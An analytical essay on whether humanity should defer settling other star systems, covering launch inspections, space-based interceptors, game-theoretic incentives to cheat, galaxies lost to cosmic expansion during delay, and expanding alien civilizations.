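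A deferral that relies on launch control therefore has to take effect before the first machine able to expand itself lands off Earth. This is much earlier than the first interstellar launch, and also earlier than the trigger that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest for resource limits, a space economy worth 1% of Earth's. Such an economy would produce more than $1 trillion a year, and it might have stopped needing parts from Earth long before reaching that size. A better trigger would be a demonstration on Earth of a factory that can make most of its own parts from raw rock. Engineers would almost certainly try that before sending one to the Moon, and inspectors could easily visit the site.

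### Shooting down rockets

A gatekeeper could also try to stop other countries' launches by force. The weapon that has drawn most attention is the space-based interceptor, a satellite that rams a rocket while its engines are still burning. The United States is developing interceptors to stop missiles under its Golden Dome programme. Twelve companies hold agreements worth up to $3.2 billion, and the U.S. Space Force plans to demonstrate an initial capability in 2028, according to its *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability*. In September 2026, American officials confirmed that the country already has weapons in orbit but would not describe them, according to Asianet Newsable's *RKLB, ASTS, SPCX, RDW Stocks Set For A Boost?*.

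The number of interceptors depends mainly on how long the target burns. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Stein, Lewis and Lair, in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, use a model that Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller developed in 1990. For rockets that leave from a small area, it comes to roughly:

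N = M × 4R² × sin L / (w × (T − d))²

Here M is the number of rockets launched at once, R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km), L is the highest latitude the system has to cover, and w is the interceptor's speed. T is how long the rocket burns, and d is the delay before the interceptor starts. N is about 5,600 for four fast North Korean missiles that burn for 100 seconds, with a 30-second delay and interceptors moving at 4 km/s. Stein and colleagues also find that this case takes more than 5,000.

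Stein and colleagues didn't apply the model to space launches, but it gives a much lower N for them. A rocket going to orbit burns for about 500 seconds. With a generous delay of 45 seconds and a latitude limit of 45 degrees north, which covers China's main launch sites, N is about 35 per rocket, or 70 with two interceptors per target. The model ignores the time an interceptor needs to accelerate, so the true number would be higher, but blocking space launches is still far easier than blocking missiles. A country that had built thousands of interceptors for missile defence could also block space launches.

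The main concern in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) is that whoever gets to space first might use such weapons to keep rivals on Earth. The paper estimates that a system to attempt this against today's fixed launch sites would cost about $150 billion to $390 billion to set up, or $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion over 20 years. It compares this with an estimate of about $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome and concludes that the United States could afford such a system.

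They also consider how the leader could exclude rivals without force, by filling the most useful orbits and claiming the best sites on the Moon. That would add only $49 billion to $73 billion to a rival's costs, or 5% to 7% of a $1 trillion programme. Nobody could enforce a deferral that way, because a determined country would pay the extra.

Stone and colleagues weigh three outcomes:

- about 10% that power in space simply mirrors power on Earth
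- about 85% that growth in space gives the first mover a large lead that a well-resourced rival could still recover from
- about 5% that blocking rivals gives it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning complete domination without effective opposition

In the 85% outcome, the lead comes mostly from the self-reinforcing growth of industry in space. The blockade adds only a little, so the 85% is not the chance that a blockade would work. The figures are judgments, not model outputs, but an estimated 5% chance of one actor permanently dominating everyone else would be alarming even if the true chance were several times lower.

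A blockade has to hold while the first mover's industry grows, but rivals could break it by launching many rockets at once, destroying the interceptors or threatening war on Earth. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study that gave small ground-launched weapons a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors. Russia and China have both tested weapons that could destroy interceptors. Cheap dummy rockets would also use up interceptors. If a system kept 70 interceptors in orbit for each rocket it expected, about two of them would be in range at any moment, and one dummy could draw both away. About a fifth of the satellites would need replacing every year in any case. Stein and colleagues conclude that interceptors are a poor choice for American security even against missiles.

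Another drawback of using interceptors to enforce a deferral is that sensors can't tell what a rising rocket is carrying. Stein and colleagues warn that a system given only 15 seconds to decide might attack peaceful space launches by mistake. Enforcers would have more time, since rockets to orbit burn for longer, but that wouldn't reveal the payload. They would have to attack every launch that inspectors hadn't cleared, and a country that lost a weather satellite this way would regard the attack as an act of war.

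Such a system might also frighten a nuclear power that fears for its deterrent, though a small system shouldn't. In the same model, stopping each of the missiles that China probably keeps in its northern silos takes about 270 interceptors. A fleet of 700, enough to stop ten space launches at once with two interceptors per target, could therefore stop only two or three of the 110 missiles in one silo field. But China would have no guarantee that the fleet would stay small.

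### When the gatekeeper exempts itself

A country that controls launch capacity could forbid everyone else's settlement probes and send its own. It would need the same launch pads, inspectors and interceptors to lock out rivals as to enforce a deferral on everyone, and the only difference would be whether it followed the rule itself.

The United States has the most control today, but SpaceX holds much of it. Dreier writes that the government and commercial space companies functionally depend on the company. SpaceX intends to use Starship mostly for its own satellites and for data centres in orbit, and isn't taking outside bookings for it. It is also one of the 12 companies developing interceptors. SpaceX has long aimed to build a city on Mars, so if Washington relied on it to enforce a deferral, the company most likely to want an exemption would be running the checks. The FAA could send its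 own inspectors, but it doesn't review payloads that the US government owns, so they wouldn't check an official American settlement mission.

Other countries have already seen how much power a private launch and satellite company can have. The Space Review's *Price it like a Tomahawk, not a Falcon 9* notes that Ukraine's access to Starlink became a point of leverage at various times after Russia's invasion in 2022, and argues that states should have their own small rockets. If a gatekeeper used its control over launches for other ends, such as trade disputes, everyone else would have a reason to build rockets it doesn't control. Small rockets couldn't carry a 12-tonne seed in one piece, but they could carry a ten-gram one, if a seed that small is possible.

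Parrack expects the United States to build the means to lock others out but not use them. He may be right, but other governments would be relying on the restraint of every future president and of whoever runs SpaceX. Foreign inspectors at American launch pads, with access to payloads and propellant records, would give those governments better evidence of compliance. The inspectors could report cheating but couldn't stop a launch, and the United States could expel them if it decided to leave the agreement.

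A rival with its own heavy rockets could respond in kind, which is a stronger check. The fewer countries that can launch heavy cargo, the easier a deferral is to enforce, but the less the others can do if the enforcer breaks it. Shared control by the United States and China, with inspectors at each other's launch pads, seems better than control by one country. China would have to take part anyway, since half a dozen of its existing rockets might be enough to land a seed. Each country would give up some secrecy about its military payloads, and neither could settle space under the pretext of stopping the other.

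## Whether states and companies would keep to a deferral

Inspectors can report cheating, but a deferral lasts only as long as the countries able to break it prefer to keep it. They may all gain if everyone waits, but each may gain more by going first while the others wait.

### A game with two countries

Suppose two countries must each choose whether to wait or go. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the country choosing.

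| | The other country waits | The other country goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 10 | 0, or 10 if you catch the other in time |
| **Go** | 15, or 0 if the other catches you in time | 5 |

"In time" means early enough to cancel the head start. Let d be the chance of that. If d is zero, going is better whatever the other country does, so both go and get 5 each instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

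Each country's best choice depends on d, the chance of detection. If the other country waits, going is worth 15 × (1 − d) on average, which is less than the 10 from waiting once d passes one third. If the other country goes, waiting is worth 10 × d, which is more than the 5 from going once d passes one half. So both countries go if d is below a third, and both wait if it is above a half. In between, each does better by doing what it expects the other to do, so the result depends on whether they trust each other to wait. At d = 40%, a country should wait if it thinks the other is more likely than not to wait.

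More generally, a country that expects the other to wait will also wait if

d > G / (G + C)

where G is what it gains from a head start that nobody stops (here 5) and C is what it loses if the others catch it in time (here 10). If the head start is worth 100 instead of 15, G rises to 90, and d has to exceed 90%.

Raising C is difficult because nobody can punish a country that has already won. If the others respond only by launching too, the cheater still gets 5, so C falls to 5 and the threshold rises from a third to a half. That response would also end the deferral.

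Some reasons for deferral lower G and others raise it. A government that fears sending out a flawed AI, or setting off a galactic catastrophe, may think that going first is worse than waiting even if nobody stops it. G is then negative, and the government needs only some assurance about its rival. But a government that accepts the argument that whoever settles first will keep nearly everything has a reason to cheat. Advocates who stress this argument to win support for a deferral may therefore also make it harder to keep.

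Companies have less to gain commercially from other stars. An investor who wants a 15% annual return values a dollar received in 40 years at less than half a cent today, and a probe travelling at a tenth of light speed would take longer than that just to reach Proxima Centauri. A founder who wants to settle the stars for its own sake wouldn't decide on this basis. Industry within the Solar System could bring returns much sooner, so most commercial pressure on a deferral would come from companies that want to operate there.

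### What a one-year lead is worth

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and lock-in*, gave an example in an interview. If a country's robots can double in number 12 times in a year, it ends the year with 2^12 = 4,096 times as many. A rival a year behind might find them already on the Moon and all the asteroids, and could hardly remove them with so much less industry.

The advantage depends on how the lead compares with the doubling time. If both sides grow at the same rate until they have used everything available, a one-year lead gives:

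| Doubling time | Leader's industry relative to the rival's | Leader's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% |
| 3 months | 16 times | 94% |
| 6 months | 4 times | 80% |
| 1 year | 2 times | 67% |
| 5 years | 1.15 times | 53% |

Nobody knows which row is right. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published a plan for surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, and they assumed each collector would take five years to build. Stone considers this far too slow for robots run by advanced AI and imagines days or weeks, though he allows that a shortage of a material, such as the argon used in ion engines, could slow construction.

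The table also shows how quickly others would have to notice a cheater. A factory that doubles every month is 64 times its original size after six months, and astronomers might take years to notice a small factory on an asteroid. Growth is slower in Stone's own version of the model, but the first mover's collectors still cover about 80 times their original area after four years. A rival that reacted only then would need $40 billion to match a $500 million start.

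One of Stone's critics replied that no such gap would open. A country able to build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, and everyone with that technology would start at once because the danger of falling behind is so obvious. That seems right for an open race. Under a deferral, though, the countries that obey would hold back while a cheater went ahead, so the rule itself could create the gap. Letting everybody develop and test the machines on Earth would shorten a cheater's lead, but also the time between a decision to cheat and a launch.

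Another critic doubted that anyone could do this in secret, because developing the missing technology would take a larger research effort than the Apollo programme. Stone thinks there is about a 20% chance that somebody could disguise such a project, and doesn't think the disguise would last long.

### Earth, the Solar System and the stars

Stone divides the contest for humanity's long-term future into three stages:

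1. On Earth, one party might come to dominate through the most powerful AI or through self-replicating machines.
2. If nobody does, one party might come to dominate the Solar System with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.
3. If that doesn't happen either, parties compete for the galaxy by sending out settlement probes.

Stone's rough guess is that the first stage settles about 70% of the outcome, the second about 30%, and the third almost nothing. A swarm that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would collect about two million times as much sunlight as falls on Earth. Stone compares a party that sends a probe straight to Alpha Centauri with one that builds a swarm first. The probe's sender needs lasers to push it and perhaps to slow it down on arrival, and the swarm's owner could block the beam. The owner could also send its own probes sooner and in greater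 numbers.

If he is right, a ban on interstellar launches covers the stage that matters least. The ban would also be easier to keep, because launching without first controlling the Sun's energy would be a poor strategy.

Stone describes how a company might win the second stage without any obvious violation. One or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining and build solar panels to power their mines. They use the power to mine more material for more panels, and once they are about five years ahead, nobody can catch up. Stone argues that each step already has a legal precedent. A government watching for a forbidden launch would see a successful mining business and no violation.

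Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that the second stage adds much. He argues that a party which starts with more than half of the world's resources and doesn't trade could gain an ever larger share of output. He guesses that Earth has enough room for growth to give that party a decisive advantage before it needs to go to space.

The argument depends on growth speeding up as an economy gets bigger. Suppose one country has 60 units of industry and another has 40, and each has a percentage growth rate proportional to its size. By the time the larger has grown a thousandfold, to 60,000, the smaller has only tripled, to about 120. If both grew at the same steady rate, the ratio would stay at 60 to 40, and an early move into space could still change the order. The assumption that the leader doesn't trade also matters, because trade and copied technology help followers keep up.

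Stone replied that a country far behind on Earth might overtake the leader by putting its effort into space early, and that space could have first-mover advantages of its own. One such advantage is the chance to shut others out, although Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse found that a blockade adds only a little to the leader's growth. He accepted that the second stage might not matter very much. If Davidson is right, whether anyone keeps a deferral depends mostly on the balance of AI power, since a country that dominates Earth can break the rule without a penalty. If Stone is right, a country losing the contest on Earth has the strongest motive to cheat, because waiting would make its defeat permanent.

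### Burning the cosmic commons

A race can also destroy much of what the racers want. "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, models colonists who arrive at a star, use its resources to launch new ships, and repeat the process at the next star. In the model, the colonists at the frontier are always descended from those who moved fastest. So whatever the first settlers valued, the frontier ends up in the hands of groups that use everything they have to expand and leave used-up star systems behind them.

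A small model shows the size of the waste. Two rivals each own half of one galaxy, and they compete for a second by burning some of what they have. Each gets a share of the second galaxy in proportion to how much it burned. If a rival burns a and the other burns b, it ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b)

Each does best, given what the other does, by burning 0.25 galaxies, which is half of what it owns. They then split the second galaxy evenly, as they could have done without burning anything, and each ends up with 0.75 galaxies instead of 1. Ten rivals under the same rule would together burn 90% of the first galaxy.

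Participants in the debate over Hanson's idea disagree about whether burning more resources wins more. A probe at 0.99c reaches a galaxy a billion light-years away about 10 million years after a light beam would, and one at 0.999c arrives only about 1 million years after it, so the faster probe would win even if it left millions of years later. But a trivial part of a galaxy's energy is enough to gain almost all of this advantage. Ignoring losses and collisions, one year of the Sun's output could give ten billion one-kilogram probes so much speed that, after a billion light-years, they would trail the light beam by less than two minutes. Dust would probably destroy the probes long before they went that fast. Rivals could still use large amounts of resources on more probes, warships to escort them, and fuel for braking, so the waste might be large even though reaching high speed takes relatively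 little energy.

The other disagreement is about negotiation. Optimists expect the parties to foresee the waste and agree to avoid it, since few of them would care about expansion above everything else. Their opponents accept that a deal is likely, but think the terms would favour whoever can credibly threaten to race. A cautious country that hates the idea of ruined galaxies can't make that threat, so it has to settle for a smaller share. A deferral has the same problem, because a government that seems willing to launch early could demand concessions for waiting, and one that sincerely wants the deferral would be in a weak position to refuse.

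### Agreeing on shares first

80,000 Hours argues that seriously delaying space activity sometimes needs "an infeasible amount of multilateral agreement". Companies want to share in a growing industry, and governments worry about reconnaissance and about rivals dominating space. It thinks a more promising approach is to decide early how to allocate property, settle disputes over it and restrict weapons. It cites the United States Constitution as an example of rules that last, because it has survived while the population grew more than 100-fold.

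Agreed shares would let everyone gain without breaking the rules. In the two-galaxy model, racing leaves each side with 0.75, so both do better under any division that gives each of them more than that. A country could also start using its share at once, which removes the long wait in which suspicion grows. 80,000 Hours warns against sharing everything, because nobody would then have much reason to develop space, and suggests rules for dividing only especially large windfalls.

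But somebody still has to enforce the shares. A country with 4,096 times its rival's industry could ignore a property treaty as easily as a treaty to wait. Countries would also have to agree on the shares first, which is the hardest question. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the newsletter writer Friedman points out that inspections can't produce a deal if one side finds the division unacceptable. He was writing about AI, where Washington would probably reject terms that let China catch up and Beijing would see terms that preserved the American lead as containment. Dividing up asteroids would raise the same problem.

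A deferral lets governments postpone the argument over how to divide space, but the delay favors some of them if their relative power is changing. A country that expects to be stronger in 20 years gains by waiting, while one that expects to be weaker would rather divide space now. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that early rules might lock in something worse than people would choose later, which is the mistake a deferral is meant to prevent. On balance, an agreement to wait seems easier to reach for other stars, and an agreement on limited shares seems easier for the Solar System.

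### How long a deal might last

A more hopeful view is that most leaders run countries that already suit them fairly well, and very rapid change threatens their position, so they may prefer a slow and predictable future to a gamble. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that countries prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on everything, which would also make a risky head start less valuable to them.

Governments also deal with each other repeatedly. If cooperation with a rival is worth 1 unit a year and a government discounts the future by 5% a year, permanently losing that cooperation would outweigh any gain from cheating below about 20 units. This deterrent works for fishing quotas and tariffs, but it fails when one successful violation makes the cheater too powerful to need anyone's cooperation. Others would have many chances to respond if the cheater's industrial capacity doubled every five years,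 but might have none if it doubled every month.

Recent dealings over AI give the hopeful view limited support. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that in September 2026 Trump rejected a call for a global slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while Chinese state media called the proposal a ploy to delay China. David Sacks, a senior adviser to Trump, said "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that later that month, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence. Leaders who feared rapid change as much as the hopeful view supposes would presumably have gone further. But both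 governments see AI as a source of power now, unlike other stars.

*AI 2040* comes closest to a forecast of how long such a deal would hold. Friedman reports that the scenario's analysis gives its US–China agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, and that individual authors put the chance of the plan happening at all between 3% and 15%. Together, these estimates imply about a 2% to 8% chance that the deal happens and lasts a decade without collapse or serious impairment.

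A 48% chance of failure in ten years amounts to about 6% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the deal's chance of surviving would be:

| Length of deferral | Chance that the deal is still working |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 52% |
| 20 years | 27% |
| 50 years | 4% |

The rate at which deals break down probably wouldn't stay constant. AI that can monitor compliance, or reliable lie detection, could make a deal more stable over time, while new technology and new leaders could undermine it.

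An AI deal also has some advantages over a space deal, since nearly all AI chips would be in data centres that each side can inspect. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, report that the monitoring equipment might raise the cost of a new data centre by only 0.1% to 1%. The AI Futures Project gives a covert AI project less than a 10% chance of winning and concludes that trying one wouldn't be worth it. That is just enough to pass the 90% threshold in the version of the game where a head start is worth 100. A reader replied that China might cheat anyway, because the deal would slow America down whether or not the covert project won.

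In *AI 2040*, each side can destroy the other's data centres if the deal breaks down, though Friedman thinks such exposed data centres might tempt someone to strike first. No comparable threat would deter a country whose probes had left, although its cities and industry on Earth would still be vulnerable.

A limit on industry in the Solar System would probably be at least as fragile as the AI deal, since it forbids something profitable and violations are harder to detect. A clause on interstellar launches should last longer because it restricts much less. Friedman recommends that AI agreements start with narrow obligations, reversible concessions and national laws that can survive a change of leader, and the interstellar clause could meet all three conditions.

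A deal that fails late might be worse than none. Rockets, robots and AI would all improve during 15 years of waiting, so when the deal collapsed, more countries would be able to launch and their industry would double faster. Davidson has raised a similar worry about AI chips that accumulate during an AI agreement. Limiting how much machinery accumulates on Earth would reduce this risk, but governments would have to agree to far more than delaying settlement.

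## How many galaxies are lost by waiting

Some galaxies would pass out of reach during a deferral. The space between distant galaxies is stretching at an accelerating rate, so neither light nor a probe leaving Earth today will ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that limit at 16.5 billion light-years. The limit shrinks every year. The Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies of its Local Group will stay within reach, because gravity holds them together.

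### The yearly loss

Cosmologists often use comoving distance, which measures how far apart galaxies are today and ignores later stretching. On this measure galaxies stay put, while light covers less ground each year as space grows. Once space has stretched by a factor of a, light covers 1/a light-years of comoving distance a year. At present a is 1, so light that leaves a year later ends up one light-year short. The reachable region is a sphere, and its volume depends on the cube of its radius, so the fraction lost in a year is three times the fractional fall in the radius:

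3 / (1.65 × 10^10) ≈ 1.8 × 10^−10

The reachable sphere loses about one part in 5.5 billion of its galaxies each year. Ord calculates that it contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, so roughly three go out of reach annually.

| Delay | Fraction lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.8 × 10^−9 | about 32 |
| 100 years | 1.8 × 10^−8 | about 320 |
| 1,000 years | 1.8 × 10^−7 | about 3,200 |
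| 1 million years | 0.018% | about 3.2 million |

Ord used the full equations for the expansion and got a loss of about 0.02% for a million-year delay, which agrees with the simple formula. For a billion years he got about 20%, against 18% from the formula. The formula fails for much longer delays. For ten billion years it gives 182%, which is impossible, while Ord's figure is about 80%. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the boundary at the same redshift as Ord does, about 1.8, and adds that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field already lie beyond it.

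The galaxies lost by waiting are those at the edge of the reachable universe, which probes would have reached last. At light speed, probes could reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion.

A star like the Sun has about five billion years left, so each year of delay also wastes roughly 2 × 10^−10 of its remaining light, about the same as the fraction of reachable galaxies lost to expansion each year. Ord thinks this might matter little to an advanced civilization, because stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas dropping matter into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. If nobody can extract energy this way, the loss from delay roughly doubles and the break-even times below are about half as long.

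### Why slower probes lose the same fraction

Suppose a probe keeps up a fraction f of the speed of light. It can reach f times as far as light can, and a year's delay shortens its reach by f light-years. The f cancels:

3f / (f × 1.65 × 10^10) = 3 / (1.65 × 10^10)

At a tenth of light speed, people could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as they could near light speed, and would lose one about every 300 years. Ord says this scaling holds down to about 2% of light speed. Below that, the result depends on which galaxies are nearby, and below about 0.2% a probe may not escape the Milky Way.

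Ord assumes that the craft restarts its engine often enough to keep its speed. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, so one launched at half the speed of light gets only about half as far as this formula suggests. Delay still puts much the same fraction of its reachable galaxies out of range, about 1.7 × 10^−10 a year on Ord's figures for the expansion.

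### A plan to reach every galaxy

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked how hard it would be to send probes to every galaxy within reach. In their proposal, a swarm of solar collectors would power the launches. Machines would take Mercury apart over about 31 years to build the swarm, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels. Magnetic launchers or lasers would then send probes straight to each galaxy, so a probe would need fuel only for braking. Each probe would carry a replicator weighing 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. The replicator would land on an asteroid, build a new swarm and send probes to the galaxy's other stars.

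They assumed that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into useful power and that the launchers waste half of it. For each speed they chose the braking rocket that seemed practical:

| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Launch mass | Probes per galaxy | Reach (light-years) | Galaxies reached | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | Fission | 35 tonnes | 2 | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes |
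| 0.8c | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 2 | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 0.99c | Antimatter | 5 kg | 40 | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

The counts include only bright galaxies, so they are lower than Ord's galaxy density would give. At a loss of 1.7 or 1.8 parts in ten billion a year, the slowest version would lose a galaxy about every 50 years and the fastest about every 16 months.

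Armstrong and Sandberg say the plan is most vulnerable to errors about dust and rocket efficiency. At 0.99c, they expect a probe on the longest route to hit an average of 3.4 grains large enough to destroy it. About one probe in 31 would get through, so they would send 40. If the dust were ten times denser, fewer than one in 10^14 would get through without a shield. If the fission rocket got half as much energy from its fuel, the probe would have to weigh nearly 10,000 tonnes instead of 35. Collecting the launch energy would still take less than a week, so the plan could tolerate this error much more easily than one about dust.

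The 30-gram figure is a guess based on acorns and bacteria. Armstrong and Sandberg's upper bound for the replicator is 500 tonnes, which would take between 938 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output, depending on the rocket. Even an 11,400-year delay would lose only about 0.0002% of the reachable galaxies.

The number of galaxies within reach depends far more on the speed of the probes than on their launch date. Probes travelling at 0.99c can reach 36 times as many galaxies as probes travelling at 0.5c, and about seven times as many even if they launch ten billion years later. This is only a weak argument for waiting, because people who send slow probes now can usually send fast ones later.

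The loss also starts only when somebody could have launched. If probes first become possible in 2080, a ban signed today and lifted in 2100 delays launch by 20 years and loses about 60 galaxies. The loss is smaller if people are allowed to build the collectors and launchers during the ban.

### If dark energy is changing

The rate of loss depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion. Ord follows the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy's density never changes and w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, is −1. If w stayed above −1/3, expansion would stop accelerating and there would be no limit on how many galaxies people could eventually reach. If w stayed below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and atoms, and a civilization might have much less time.

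Recent maps of galaxies from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) suggest that dark energy is changing. *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) puts the evidence at about two standard deviations using DESI data alone and around three in combination with other data, and *Beyond j=1* (2026) gives three to four. Physicists usually want five before they claim a discovery. In the best-fitting formula, w was below −1 in the early universe, has since risen above it, and becomes large and positive in the far future, so dark energy would stop driving acceleration. *Questioning Cosmic Acceleration with DESI* (2025) predicts that expansion itself will stop. But these predictions extrapolate from a formula fitted to the past, and *DESI Dark Secrets* calls the formula's long-run behaviour odd. If the trend is real, waiting would probably lose us fewer galaxies than the table suggests.

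### Lives forgone

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many fewer people would live if space settlement were delayed. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, contains about 10^13 stars, that machines around each star could do 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second. Those figures allow 10^38 people to live at a time, so a century's delay means about 10^38 fewer lives, or 10^29 fewer per second by his rounding. If people have to be biological and each star supports ten billion of them, a second's delay still means more than ten trillion fewer lives.

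These figures are about unused energy in nearby galaxies, while Ord's are about distant galaxies passing out of reach. The energy figures also overstate the loss from a late start. A civilization that begins a century late can last a century longer, unless its stars have burned down in the meantime, so the only permanent loss is the starlight wasted before it begins. Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, adds that such estimates are about how many people could exist, not how many to expect.

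Bostrom used his own figures to argue for caution. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can influence would last years or decades. He concluded that cutting existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Writers who cite his phrase "astronomical waste" now usually mean the loss from expansion that fails or goes wrong, not from expansion that starts late, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page of that name.

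His argument favours whatever reduces risk most, which is not necessarily deferral. Someone who thinks settlements on other worlds would protect people from extinction could use it to argue for launching early.

### The break-even

Let g be the fraction by which waiting raises the expected value of settlement, and T the number of years waited. Waiting breaks even when

(1 + g) × (1 − 1.8 × 10^−10 × T) = 1

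For small gains, T is about g divided by 1.8 × 10^−10, so a 1% gain offsets a delay of about 55 million years. Ord's figure is 50 million years for a loss of 1%. A one-point rise in the chance of success raises expected value by more than 1%. A rise from 50% to 51%, for example, increases it by 2%, which offsets about 110 million years. A deferral of 100 years needs to raise expected value by only one part in 55 million to break even.

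The break-even wait is the longest that a given gain could justify, and the best wait is much shorter. Suppose that launching now carries a 10% risk of losing everything, and that research cuts the remaining risk by 1% a year. The first year of waiting then adds about 0.1% to expected value, over five million times the loss from cosmic expansion. The yearly benefit shrinks as the risk does, and it falls below the yearly loss after about 1,550 years, which is the best time to launch. If research cut the remaining risk by 5% a year instead, the best wait would be about 340 years.

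This argument assumes that waiting produces a gain. If people waited a century and then settled as they would have anyway, they would lose 320 galaxies without gaining anything. Waiting could also make things worse, for example if the world fell under one bad government in the meantime. Suppose a deferral has a 60% chance of adding 0.1% to expected value and a 40% chance of removing 0.1%. The average gain is 0.02%, which is still enough to justify waiting about a million years. If the chances are reversed, even a short deferral is a mistake, mainly because of the average loss of 0.02%, with the lost galaxies adding a trivial amount.

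The expansion of the universe is a poor argument against deferring space settlement for a few decades or centuries. Opponents of deferral need a different argument, such as the risk of disasters on Earth during the wait or of aliens settling galaxies first.

### Other ways to value the future

The break-even calculation assumes that twice as many galaxies are worth twice as much. If value grows only with the square root of resources, delay loses half as much value, and a 1% gain justifies waiting about 110 million years. If a single galaxy is enough for everything worth doing, delay loses nothing, because the Milky Way will still be within reach. Anyone who expects settlement to create more suffering than happiness would count losing galaxies as a benefit.

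It also assumes that a life counts the same whenever it is lived. Suppose instead that people value everything 0.1% less for each year they have to wait. A 1% gain then justifies only about ten years of delay. But Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light-years away, so at that rate anything that happens there is worth practically nothing today. Such people might object to delaying settlement of the nearest stars, but not because of lost galaxies. Bostrom says his conclusion holds with some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny. At one part in a billion a year, a 1% gain would justify 10 million years of delay.

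### Giving little weight to possible people

The lives lost through delay are mostly those of people who would otherwise have come into existence. Giving these people a small weight has little effect on the break-even point, because the same weight applies to the lives gained through safer settlement and so cancels out. The answer changes only when the weight is so small that the interests of people alive today outweigh everything else.

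If only existing people matter morally, losing galaxies is bad only for those who might live long enough to use them. Bostrom argued in 2003 that existing people had at least a 1% chance of living that long, because medicine might halt ageing. Someone who holds this view should want fast progress as well as safety, since anyone who dies before ageing is halted gets no benefit from the galaxies.

He worked this out for AI in a later paper. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumed that people have an average of 40 years left and that superintelligent AI could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it carries a chance x of killing everyone, launching now gives longer lives on average when

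(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. When he let the risk fall over time, the best delay was usually under ten years. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be about 33%. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as mostly in favour of rushing to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A reply in the *Optimal timing for superintelligence* discussion on the forum LessWrong, apparently by Bostrom himself, says that he wouldn't endorse this moral view all things considered and sees it as one part of a more plausible one.

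Bostrom's calculation is about delaying AI, and curing ageing doesn't require settling other galaxies. The calculation therefore counts against deferring settlement by slowing AI, as *AI 2040* proposes. It is little reason to oppose a deferral that only stops probes from leaving the Solar System, because existing people would lose almost nothing. They would also gain little, because most of the disasters such a deferral is meant to prevent would happen long after their deaths, unless medicine had extended their lives by then.

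## Expanding alien civilizations as a cost of delay

Cosmic expansion will carry galaxies out of everyone's reach, but an alien civilization could also get to them first. Each year of delay would give it another year to spread. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how common such civilizations are and how soon people would meet one. It considers civilizations that expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy, which it calls "loud" or "grabby". Nobody has seen one, so the case for them rests mostly on indirect evidence, namely how early in the history of the universe humans appeared.

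### Why humans seem early

In 1983 Brandon Carter proposed that life has to pass several "hard steps" on the way from dead matter to a species like ours. Each step would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable, so most planets never finish. The chance that a planet completes n hard steps within time t is proportional to

t^n

If advanced life requires n unlikely steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has 10^n times the chance of producing it, which is a million times for six steps. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics because a cell usually needs several rare mutations before it turns cancerous.

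The number of hard steps, n, has to be estimated from Earth's history. On the few planets that complete every step before their habitable period ends, each step takes the same time on average, however difficult it is, and the time left over has the same average. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, so each of these n + 1 intervals would average 5.4 / (n + 1) billion years. The roughly 1.1 billion years that remain give about four steps, and the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear give about 12. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

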